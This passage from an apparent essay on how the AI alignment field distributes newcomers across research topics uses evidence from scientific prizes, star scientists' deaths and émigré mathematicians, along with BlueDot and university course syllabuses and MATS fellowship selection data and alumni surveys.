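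Grants don't seem to explain the difference. Jin and colleagues could trace NIH funding for 2,853 of the topics, and it stayed roughly level after the prize. Prize money was also only weakly associated with growth, with topics whose prizes came with money growing 1.9% more in citations. If the prizes had an effect, it probably came mostly from prestige.

It is less certain whether the prizes caused the growth. Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. The experts on prize committees may notice that a topic is about to grow before paper and citation counts reflect it, and matching topics on past growth can't rule that out. Growth was greatest when the prize rewarded recent work, but this fits both explanations, because recent discoveries are the most likely to have obvious follow-up questions and are also the ones a prize can make better known.

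Jin and colleagues also linked a prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, so some "prizewinning" topics had little to do with the award. This noise would tend to hide part of any real effect.

The same timing problem would arise with a list of alignment problems, such as the one on emergent misalignment, which followed a surprising result. A scientific prize also differs from most problem lists because it goes to work that has already succeeded, which shows newcomers that the topic can lead to discoveries and recognition. A list recommends unanswered questions, and how persuasive it is depends on who is behind it.

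### Who enters when a star dies

Prominent researchers can shape a field just by working in it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm to identify 3,076 small subfields of articles related to these scientists' last papers. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around scientists who were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's age and the original paper's journal, year and citations.

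After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, so the increase from everyone else offset their decline within five years. The increase was concentrated in influential work. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase.

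Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's old competitors. Few of these scientists were complete beginners. They addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature and seldom cited earlier papers from the subfield.

Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had served on NIH funding panels and another three had been journal editors, too few to explain the results. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of stars who were above the median for citations, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% for those below it. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Close-knit subfields may have been harder to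 enter even after a death, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The deaths are a good natural experiment because few of them could have been related to the subfield's prospects. About 41% were sudden, and entry by outsiders rose after those too. The explanation that outsiders had been reluctant to enter is less certain, because it relies on comparisons between subfields that may differ in other ways.

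Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. The life sciences contain many small, largely separate subfields, and one person can dominate a subfield for decades. Alignment research is younger, and its programs recruit outsiders. A famous mentor who opens a stream brings people in, even if the same reputation discourages others from starting a rival approach. The drop in collaborators' work seems more likely to apply to alignment. When one mentor supports most of the work in an area, as can happen in the smaller parts of alignment, the people around that mentor may do much less of it if the mentor leaves.

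Deaths provide little evidence about how much mentors influence their trainees' topics. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier study of prizewinners and their students, in which the most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors. This suggests that research skills can transfer between topics. But already exceptional students may be the most able to leave their mentor's subject, so the study doesn't show that leaving made them successful. It also doesn't show what most students do.

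### Mathematicians after the Soviet Union

New arrivals can also change a field. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after 1992, and about a third of them eventually settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed its own specialties during decades of isolation from the West. Partial and ordinary differential equations, for example, made up almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but about 5% of American ones. The arrivals therefore suddenly gave some American mathematicians many new colleagues in their area and others almost none.

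In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) used the publication records of 78,684 American mathematicians to see who changed fields after the Soviet Union collapsed. They called the ten most popular fields in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". Before the collapse, Americans who had started their careers in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35% of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 this share had risen to about half. Their probability of writing in the other group of fields rose by about 12 percentage points relative to other American mathematicians, after allowing for differences between individuals.

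Some of that movement would have happened without the immigrants. Mathematicians in other countries also moved away from Soviet-style fields, and the American shift was only 3.1 points larger than theirs. But other countries received Soviet mathematicians too, so this comparison leaves out part of the effect. Weighted by earlier publications, the arrivals added 3.4% to the supply of mathematicians in the United States and 2.0% elsewhere. Borjas and Doran use this difference in supply to scale up the 3.1-point gap, and estimate that immigration accounted for about 7.5 points of the American shift. They assume that changing fashions in mathematics affected every country equally.

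Mathematicians usually published about once a year, but before 1992, those from Soviet-style fields took an average of 2.3 years to produce their first paper in an American-style field. After 1992, they took 5.1 years. They may have needed longer to retrain because so many people were moving at once, or mathematicians who were already struggling to publish may have decided to try another field. Borjas and Doran can't tell which. The most productive mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields. Borjas and Doran think these mathematicians gained enough from the newcomers' ideas to make up for the competition.

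The barrier ARENA participants described was small by comparison. Learning course material is a much smaller achievement than publishing a first paper, but few of the participants had to give up a specialty in which they already had a reputation.

The mathematicians who entered the profession after 1992 are the closest match to newcomers in alignment, because they had no old field to leave. In 1989, 32.7% of new American mathematicians published their first paper in a Soviet-style field, and by 2007 about 22% did. Relative to new mathematicians in other countries, the American share fell by 5.5 percentage points after 1992, about a sixth of its earlier level. Established mathematicians in Soviet-style fields had been writing at least 65% of their papers in those fields, and that share fell by an extra 3.1 points, less than a twentieth of its earlier level. The two groups are not strictly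 comparable, but newcomers seem to have responded several times as strongly in proportion to their starting share.

That is what one would expect if established researchers stay on their topics because switching is hard. It suggests that in alignment, influences such as a syllabus, a mentor or a job offer will have the most effect on newcomers.

The direction of the response is harder to apply to alignment. New mathematicians avoided crowded fields, while the worry in alignment is that newcomers flock to them. Borjas and Doran stress that demand for academic mathematicians hardly grows when more of them arrive, so each immigrant was a competitor for jobs and attention. In alignment, the popular areas have also offered new positions, as when Anthropic hires its former fellows. While an area's employers are hiring, a newcomer can reasonably see crowding as a sign of opportunity. If hiring slowed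 and the area stayed crowded, the mathematicians' experience would be a better guide.

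## What the courses and reading lists teach

If newcomers respond more strongly than established researchers to the material a field presents, the content of introductory courses matters. Syllabuses are good evidence of that content, though not of what students do next, and many old versions survive.

### One syllabus over five years

AGI Safety Fundamentals, which became BlueDot Impact's alignment course, has the longest record. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early Cambridge syllabus, gives a good idea of the early course. Four of its eight weeks cover artificial general intelligence and how it could go wrong. One week is about learning from human data, and another is about breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, a form of scalable oversight that the list places among the field's "most prominent research directions". Interpretability shares a week called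 "other paradigms" with embedded agency (the puzzle of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it) and open-ended AI. The last week covers governance. Ngo's late 2021 version was similar, and paired interpretability with MIRI's mathematical agenda.

In 2022, Ngo gave interpretability its own week, while agent foundations shared the last taught week with governance and careers. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* had two units on scalable oversight and one each on interpretability, governance and agent foundations. Governance and agent foundations were options for the same week, and governance was the default, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, one person's notes on the course. By March 2024 the course no longer included agent foundations, and the sessions in BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) cover training on human or AI feedback, scalable oversight,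 mechanistic interpretability and technical governance.

BlueDot Impact also published a list of topics its June 2024 course left out. The list included agent foundations, cooperative AI (how several AI systems interact), model organisms, technical moral philosophy and developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure changes during training. The course also omitted shard theory, the idea that training gives an AI many context-dependent drives instead of one goal, as well as imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, two ways for an AI to learn from human behavior that Ngo had taught in 2021. The list for the October 2024 course was almost the same.

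The reason given for these omissions is that an eight-week course can't cover everything. But when the June course gained a session, the organizers used it for robustness, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and control. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that robustness and unlearning were "actively pursued research agendas missing from the course" and that participants had expressed interest in them. The organizers also wanted to move AI control out of the governance session and bring the course up to the usual eight weeks. At least in this case, the course followed what researchers and participants already cared about.

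Agent foundations did less well on both tests and was cut. A commenter under *How educational courses help build fields*, an essay by a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, was tempted to start a separate course in response, but still thought the cut was reasonable. To the commenter, this work seemed less pressing if powerful AI was coming soon, and most beginners would gain little from a week on it. The organizers' own list includes the opposing point that the course mostly covers empirical work on today's kinds of AI, and that future systems may use different technology.

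BlueDot Impact made a larger revision in 2025. According to its *Course portfolio vision* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 convinced the team that its courses weren't comprehensive enough. After more than 50 interviews with experts, the team organized its teaching around five layers of defense, from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt. Interpretability and evaluations belong to the layer that detects danger, and governance has its own course.

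BlueDot Impact's current technical course has one unit on evaluations and one on interpretability. BlueDot Impact lists 2 hours 40 minutes for evaluations, if a participant picks one of four company case studies, and 2 hours 35 minutes for interpretability. Each takes up almost a quarter of the listed time for units two to five. The interpretability readings in *Unit 4* now include model organisms, which the 2024 courses left out.

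Participants' ratings influenced these revisions less than one might expect. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that people found AI control the less relevant part of its session, and that BlueDot Impact was considering dropping it. BlueDot still advertises control as one of its topics.

### Counting sessions

To show how far these choices were specific to BlueDot, the comparison below adds MAIA's summer 2026 reading group at MIT and two university courses. Harvard's graduate course *CS 2881R* listed 13 lectures (Barak, 2025), and Stanford's CS120 was mainly about current systems (Stanford, 2024).

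The shares are based on session titles and, for MIT and Harvard, the short topic lists beneath them. They exclude introductions to machine learning, icebreakers, project weeks, unnamed guest lectures and sessions only about careers. A session on several topics is divided equally among them. "Present-day harms" covers the effects of AI systems already in use, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, job losses and surveillance, but not attacks on a model's safeguards.

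| Course | Sessions | Interpret-ability | Scalable oversight | Evaluations | Agent foundations | Governance | Present-day harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, late 2021 | 7 | 7% | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| Ngo, 2022 | 7 | 14% | 14% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | 7 | 14% | 29% | 0% | 0 or 14% | 14 or 0% | 0% |
| BlueDot Impact, March 2024 | 6 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
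| BlueDot Impact, from June 2024 | 7 | 14% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| BlueDot Impact, current | 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAIA, 2026 | 7 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Stanford, 2024 | 17 | 12% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Barak, Harvard, 2025 | 13 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In a course of five to seven sessions, each session accounts for 14 to 20 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Titles also don't show everything a session covers. BlueDot's current course covers scalable oversight without giving it a unit, and its 2024 governance session covered how to measure a model's risks, which overlaps with evaluations. Some readings in its interpretability unit are about a model's written reasoning or tested behavior rather than its internal computations, so a stricter count would put interpretability's share below 20%.

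Interpretability is the only one of these topics that every course covers, but it never gets more than a fifth of the sessions. Much of the remaining time goes to explaining what advanced AI might do and why it might pursue the wrong goals. None of the courses after 2023 has a session on agent foundations. This has probably affected how many newcomers considered the topic, though courses may have dropped it because fewer people were working on it.

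The universities give more attention to harms from current systems. Barak's lectures include economic impacts, content policies, emotional reliance, and military and surveillance uses. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe a seven-week course they built at a Japanese university around risks such as hallucination, bias and attacks on a model's instructions. They had surveyed AI safety curricula worldwide and found relatively few courses in Japan that taught both AI use and systematic safety testing.

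The opening chapter of the textbook for the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* divides catastrophic risk into malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs. It presents misalignment as one danger among several, whereas the first weeks of Ngo's syllabus explain why misalignment is the central one.

How much practice people get may matter more than how many sessions a topic gets. Interpretability was the best-liked session in BlueDot's June 2024 course, but it also drew the most complaints, because many participants found the readings hard. Jones reports that BlueDot added links to outside coding exercises, including ARENA's for interpretability, and the current course still lists ARENA as an optional resource. So a participant who enjoys the interpretability unit can start writing code the same week.

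The course gave people curious about agent foundations a few pointers. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that rarely more than 20 participants had read any given optional resource. If participants treated the pointers to omitted topics the same way, few would have followed them far.

MIT's advice on choosing a problem may have a similar effect. In MAIA's *Week 8*, participants learn to ask which problems are tractable, neglected or high-impact, to design fast experiments, and to run the most informative ones first. This is sensible advice for work on existing models, but it doesn't help much with a problem in agent foundations that nobody yet knows how to test.

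### A shared starting point

Before there was a course, the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, or to ask researchers directly. The co-founder's essay describes an early Cambridge reading group where newcomers came once and didn't return because they couldn't follow the discussion, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. A curriculum saved both groups time, helped people who were too shy to approach an expert, and gave critics something specific to object to. The essay claims that the course raised the level of conversation at job interviews, though this rests on what people told the organizers.

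The syllabus spread beyond Cambridge. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) listed Ngo's curriculum first on a page of course materials and linked to a version for groups that preferred to read during their meetings. Later courses have kept some of its vocabulary. In 2021 Ngo taught the difference between outer alignment (giving a system the right goal or reward) and inner alignment (making sure the system learns that goal). BlueDot's March 2024 participants sorted case studies into these two types, and MIT's 2026 course has a week on each.

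The essay explicitly presents this as a goal. It argues that a field forms when people think about a problem within roughly the same framework, and that a curriculum passes on its designer's picture of the field. This is also why people worry about inherited frames. People who learn to divide alignment into outer and inner problems will find it easier to talk to each other, but may be slower to notice a problem that fits neither category. One BlueDot facilitator complained that the techniques in the June 2024 course didn't help people address the fundamental problems underlying alignment. The essay also acknowledges that people who had worked through the original material alone were likely to become successful researchers. They may already have been unusually able, so this doesn't show that a course would have made them less original.

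Course designers have tried to limit the danger. In Alignment 201, a more advanced course that MATS used before replacing it with its own material, Ngo told readers not to assume a consensus about any research direction and to develop their own views. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, from its last alignment course, included a long list of reasons why interpretability might help and an essay arguing against almost all of them. This gave readers some reason to doubt the value of interpretability, whereas players in the Vienna experiment had no reason to doubt the value of the revealed ruby. But a critique of interpretability still keeps people thinking about interpretability and doesn't introduce them to anything the course omits.

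### Drawing one's own map

The Alignment Mapping Program, intended as a step between an introductory course and a fellowship like MATS, tries a different order. Its organizers at AI Safety Collab argue in *The Alignment Mapping Program* that teaching existing frameworks can stifle independent thought. Participants spend the first week listing ways that misaligned AI could cause harm and grouping them into problems and subproblems. In the second week, they pick the most important subproblems, sketch solutions and look for ways these could fail. In the third week, they work out where their own strengths fit.

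They study established researchers, such as Olah and Paul Christiano, only after this, and compare each one's approach with their own map. They build a simplified model of how each researcher thinks, which the program calls a "shoulder mentor". The eighth and final week is for planning research projects.

About 25 people took part in the 2024 pilot, in four online groups and one in Gothenburg. Participants liked the first three weeks, but around 30% dropped out after them. Some found the reading excessive or the exercises vague. One participant objected to building the rest of the course on newcomers' first plans, because their ideas are too raw and changeable. This is an objection to the method itself, since a map drawn in week one may just be a poor version of something the participant has already read online.

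Three of the five people who answered a survey thought every AI safety researcher should take the program. Five answers from 25 participants is weak evidence, and those who dropped out may have been less likely to reply. The organizers don't report which topics people chose afterwards or whether their maps differed from a standard syllabus. It would be easy to test how the readings affect the maps by having one group draw them before the readings and another group after.

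### What participants did next

The courses reach enough people that even a small effect on their choice of research topics would matter. The second round of AGI Safety Fundamentals drew 230 applicants, and the 2022 alignment course drew 450. By 2025, BlueDot had trained about 5,000 people across all its subjects.

The best before-and-after figures are about careers. Of the 342 people who received places on the 2022 course, the organizers counted 18 who were already working on AI safety and 123 who were doing so roughly full-time about two years later. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had wanted to enter the field when they applied. The organizers believe that most of the other 20 would not have joined it without the course. But they did not compare participants with rejected applicants, and AI safety was hiring more people over those years. The figures also don't show whether participants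 changed topics, such as by arriving interested in governance and going on to work on interpretability.

Harvard's AI safety course attracted 274 expressions of interest, and 65 students were enrolled when Harvard (2025) evaluated it. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak calls it a "tasting menu" of many subjects. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment to get in, and students recreated one of five suggested papers for the midterm. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant describes gathering a long list of ideas for final projects, some from outside researchers.

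About five projects came from that list, probably between a sixth and a third of the total, since most students worked in groups of two to four. The assistant noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics from the lectures, such as persona vectors, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to character traits. So the lectures may have influenced students' choices more than the list did. But lecturers also choose topics that are already exciting, and these students might have found persona vectors on their own. In an anonymous survey with 21 responses, some students said the course had confirmed their interests rather than redirected them.

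Course participants occasionally report a change of direction. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer says that the unit on mechanistic interpretability changed what they were working on. People whose plans stayed the same have less reason to write about it.

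## What the records of research fellowships show

A research fellowship has to put each newcomer on a project, unlike a course, which people can finish without deciding what to work on. MATS has published enough about this process for readers to follow the decisions from the choice of mentors to the final talks and, less completely, into fellows' later careers.

### A cohort dominated by interpretability

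In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows, then called scholars. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. In a comment under the retrospective, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote that 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of AI behavior, 17% on oversight and control, 8% on agent foundations, and 3% on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification). That is about 28 people on interpretability and five on agent foundations.

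Rocket and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability was overrepresented. MATS had about 60 fellows and the field had about 500 technical researchers, so they warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition" of the field. For the next program, they planned to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and increase the shares of evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

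A cohort of 60 people equals 12% of a field of 500, but it would change the balance between areas by much less. Suppose 25% of the 500 already worked on interpretability. Adding 63 newcomers, 44% of them in interpretability, would raise the share to about 27%. Four such cohorts would raise it to about 31% if nobody else joined the field. Even these figures assume that every fellow was new to alignment research, stayed in it and kept the same topic.

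In the previous cohort, in summer 2023, about a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues. Mechanistic interpretability's share rose to 37% in the winter, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because a summer project could fall into several categories. MATS had a similar number of applicants for both cohorts, 461 in summer and 429 in winter, but only seven of the winter's 23 mentors had mentored for it before. The rise therefore probably had more to do with the change of mentors than with a sudden change in what newcomers wanted.

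### From advisors to projects

MATS staff now pick outside advisors, who help choose mentors by rating the candidates. The mentors then choose fellows, and the projects follow from these choices. MATS calls the whole process a "chain of trust".

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows. MATS expected to take 80. Its staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisors scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and could suggest how many fellows each should have. The median applicant received four reviews.

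As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average rating of 7 or more. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected its advisors were biased. It paid special attention to specialists' ratings in areas it considered neglected, but gave no standard for deciding which areas those were. It made an exception for one very prominent researcher who applied late. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and the final cohort had 77 fellows.

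| Track, winter 2024–25 | Would-be mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 31% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 22% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 23% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 10% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 13% |

The agency track combines agent foundations with cooperative AI, shard theory and research on how AI systems could learn human values, so its 13% can't be compared directly with the earlier 8% for agent foundations alone. The figures for interpretability are easier to compare. In a year, the share of fellows working on interpretability fell from 44% to 23%, and their number fell from about 28 to 18 even though the cohort had grown.

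More people applied to mentor in interpretability than in any other track, but they had the lowest acceptance rate. If MATS had accepted the same proportion from every track, it would have had ten or eleven interpretability mentors instead of seven. Six of the 12 advisors worked on some form of interpretability, so advisors favoring their own area doesn't explain the result. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker on average, or specialists may have judged them more strictly. But the result also matches what MATS had said it wanted, and it shows that a program can accept a different mix of mentors from the mix that applies. Interpretability's share fell less among fellows than among mentors, because each interpretability mentor got 2.6 fellows on average, compared with 1.7 in agency and 1.3 in governance.

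MATS at first published only summary statistics about its advisors, such as how many worked on each area. A commenter objected that this wasn't enough for outsiders to judge whether to trust the process, and asked for names. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that anonymity let them be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and doesn't have a great track record, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named.

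MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. At least three of the ten (Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey) had been MATS mentors in 2023. MATS says it ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves. For summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor, it kept the same ten advisors and added five more, including two who study cooperation between AI systems. The ratings are still private, so an outsider can't tell whether a rejected research agenda got low scores from specialists in its area or from people who doubted the whole area.

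The mentors MATS selects choose their own fellows, and in winter 2023–24 individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. They often use demanding tests, which favor people who already know the subject. One mentor asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda, who has also published a long list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in that field.

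Nanda's selection process also teaches mechanistic interpretability. He admitted 30 people to a month of remote training that winter and kept ten, who made up about a sixth of the whole cohort. Jay Bailey, who did the training a year earlier but didn't get a place, said it helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue the field long term. By summer 2026, according to MATS, Nanda had worked with about 60 of its fellows, or roughly a tenth of everyone it has taken. One mentor's interests can therefore shape a good part of a program's output.

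Fellows vary in how much freedom they have over their projects. In summer 2023, about a quarter said they had complete control over their research direction, another quarter had picked from a list or been assigned a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. Freedom still varied widely in MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort. In a stream on scheming (AI systems hiding their real aims from their overseers), the mentors set the overall direction, while one biosecurity mentor gave his fellow a lot of freedom. But even fellows with complete control first had to convince a mentor in a particular area.

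General teaching about the field seems to have had less effect than mentors did. In summer 2023, around a quarter of fellows attended none of the discussion groups for Alignment 201, and some mentors told their fellows to give the course low priority. That winter, seven discussions on strategy replaced the course, including one on how to prioritize AI safety research. The median fellow attended four, and more than half of fellows would have preferred fewer.

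Funders' preferences have some influence on which fellows and projects continue. When MATS selected winter 2023–24 fellows for a four-month extension, it considered their mentors' endorsements, grades for their research plans and whether they had found outside funding, which it treated as an independent check on quality. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants for AI safety, backed 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it. Thirty-six fellows took part in the extension, and MATS found that 75% had published results in some form, including forum posts and code.

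### Governance, ERA and Astra

Before the winter 2023–24 career fair, 23 fellows said which organizations they most wanted to meet, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. Kidd thought this was natural, because those companies have leading teams in the areas most fellows worked on. A commenter who works in AI policy disagreed, arguing that fellows' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". The commenter cited ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, which had shifted toward governance and planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance.

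Kidd answered that MATS had been trying to recruit governance mentors for some time. In 2023 it approached seven people, and only one was interested. For its next two programs it contacted 25, and seven were interested. He thought ERA and similar fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that some governance researchers might avoid MATS because of its association with alignment and with the Berkeley community around it. In summer 2024, at least four of MATS's 40 mentors were in governance. The following winter, 10% of its fellows were.

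ERA's plan supports the commenter's view that a program can decide what its fellows work on, but it covers only one cohort, was reported by someone outside ERA, and doesn't show what the fellows eventually did. According to Kidd, the decision also depends on which mentors are willing to come, so the two programs' choices are connected. If ERA takes the governance mentors, MATS will look more technical than the field as a whole, and the concentration at MATS will be higher than the concentration across all fellowships.

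The Astra Fellowship is a closer substitute for MATS than ERA is. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran it at the same time as the winter 2023–24 MATS program. One MATS fellow would otherwise have gone to Astra, and some mentors said they would have mentored for another program. If these people would have done similar work elsewhere, MATS affected where they worked more than what they researched. Whether a newcomer joins MATS or ERA is more likely to affect which field she ends up in.

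### Larger cohorts, broader tracks

MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest program up to then, compared with 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023. The additional mentors give newcomers more research agendas to choose from, although many mentors share a stream.

MATS's autumn 2026 program had seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two were new. Interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control all come mainly under empirical research, so the tracks can't show whether interpretability has stayed near 23%.

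The word "interpretability" has also become a less reliable guide to what fellows do. Nanda now describes his approach as pragmatic. It includes close study of a model's internals, but also simpler methods such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

An unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 applications gives a rough idea of demand. Its page *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* lists 604 applicants to interpretability streams, 699 to streams on dangerous-capability evaluations and 627 to streams on oversight and control. Interpretability no longer stands out in these totals, but they leave out Nanda's stream, which had its own selection process. Interpretability also had the most applicants per stream of the three, since it had only eight streams, compared with 11 for evaluations and 13 for oversight and control.

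Mathematical skill was the strongest predictor of which applicants the interpretability mentors wanted, though this is based on a small number of successful applicants. The agent foundations mentor in summer 2026 was looking for both mathematical and philosophical ability, which suggests that interpretability and agent foundations compete for some of the same people.

### What fellows would have done otherwise

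At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing without it. The most common answer, given by 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 13% said they would be doing such research with a mentor, 21% said they would be working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said they would be taking classes.

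More than a third would have been doing alignment research anyway. If they were already in the field and would have chosen the same topics, the two-point shift toward interpretability in the example above shrinks to less than 1.5 points. In summer 2023, when fellows could give several answers, 50% mentioned independent research, 46% self-study and 41% a job at a technology company.

These answers are useful because the winter fellows gave theirs before they could know how the program would turn out. But the answers describe activities, with little detail about topics. One fellow expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship". Another would have been writing a thesis in pure mathematics, probably unrelated to alignment. MATS may have changed the second fellow's subject, but for the first it mainly changed the working conditions.

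In their answers to MATS, 74% of mentors said mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing outside the program, so some of the fellows' work replaced work by more experienced people on the same agenda. When MATS asked about their biggest impact, one mentor named a project on benchmarks for interpretability that otherwise wouldn't have happened. Another credited an earlier cohort with the whole line of work on steering vectors, a technique for changing a model's behavior by adding a pattern to its internal activity. A third said at least one of their fellows had an offer from someone else, so the people who gained most from the extra places may have been other applicants.

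### What alumni say

Of the 46% of alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 78% were working on alignment or control, either at an organization or independently. If none of the others were, the true figure would be about 36%. That is an extreme assumption, and MATS has since reported in its call for summer 2026 applications that about 80% of its alumni as a whole worked directly in AI safety or security. It now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026.

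High retention is compatible with either explanation, since people already committed to the field when they arrived would probably stay. The questions about research output come closer to measuring what would have happened without MATS. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program, most often as a post on LessWrong. Among those who answered a question about MATS's contribution, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

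Some alumni described larger effects. A founder of the research organization Timaeus thought something like its agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had accelerated it by more than a year. The response about Cadenza Labs, another new alignment organization, was that it probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. One respondent probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another said that without MATS they would likely have spent some time on agent foundations later.

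MATS ran another alumni survey in 2025, which 123 people chose to answer. According to the same unsigned analysis, the benefits respondents cited most often were research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). All of these help someone stay in research, whatever the topic. The listed benefits didn't include a change of direction, and only six people chose "other", so the survey can't show how common such changes were.

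### Shaping interests or gathering them

MATS selects people who already have some direction. It tells applicants that the strongest candidates have research experience or skills relevant to their chosen stream, and that it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15%. With more applicants for each place, mentors can more easily insist on people who have already worked on their topic, so selection has probably become more important.

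Adam Karvonen and Can Rager were both interested in interpretability before they joined Nanda's MATS stream in summer 2024. Karvonen had already done independent interpretability research, including a paper on a language model trained on chess games, according to his MATS profile. Rager, who has a physics degree, moved into interpretability through ARENA and AI Safety Camp, according to his. Those programs may have given Rager his interest, but a study of MATS alone would count their influence as MATS selecting someone who was already interested.

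MATS may also select for agreement about what matters. Applicants for summer 2026 had to rank AI risks and were scored on how closely their order matched a reference order. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, mentors put 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth on their lists of applicants they wanted, but only 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. The score may partly reflect knowledge or care in filling out the form, and it predicted much less among applicants who reached the last stage. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

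Many applicants, however, were flexible about their area. In the unsigned analysis, 1,059 people applied to streams in summer 2026, but the totals for interpretability, capability evaluations, and oversight and control add up to 1,930. At least 267 people must have applied both to an evaluations stream and to an oversight or control stream, and the number was probably much higher. Some may have applied widely just to improve their chances, but even then, the mentor who accepted them determined what they worked on.

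Applicants' rankings of the streams also show that their prior preferences only partly determined where they ended up. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the remaining 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. A fourth choice may still be in the same area as the first, so these figures don't show how many people changed topic.

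The records fit a program that mostly gathers people who already want to work on AI safety, but has more influence over which part of it they work on. That influence could last. Nanda commented under the winter retrospective that fellows often, though not always, want to stay in the area they worked on at MATS. Someone like Karvonen would have been expected to stay in interpretability anyway, but a ten-week placement could decide the next several years for someone who applied to three kinds of stream and got into one.

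MATS could measure this by comparing its fellows with the applicants it narrowly turned away, as in the example of Mara's hundred colleagues. In summer 2026, mentors listed 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 were waitlisted, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Most had probably ranked their preferred streams before learning the result, so MATS could check whether the two groups started with similar interests. With groups this small, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points in their later topics could easily be due to chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts.

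## What publication counts show about concentration and neglect

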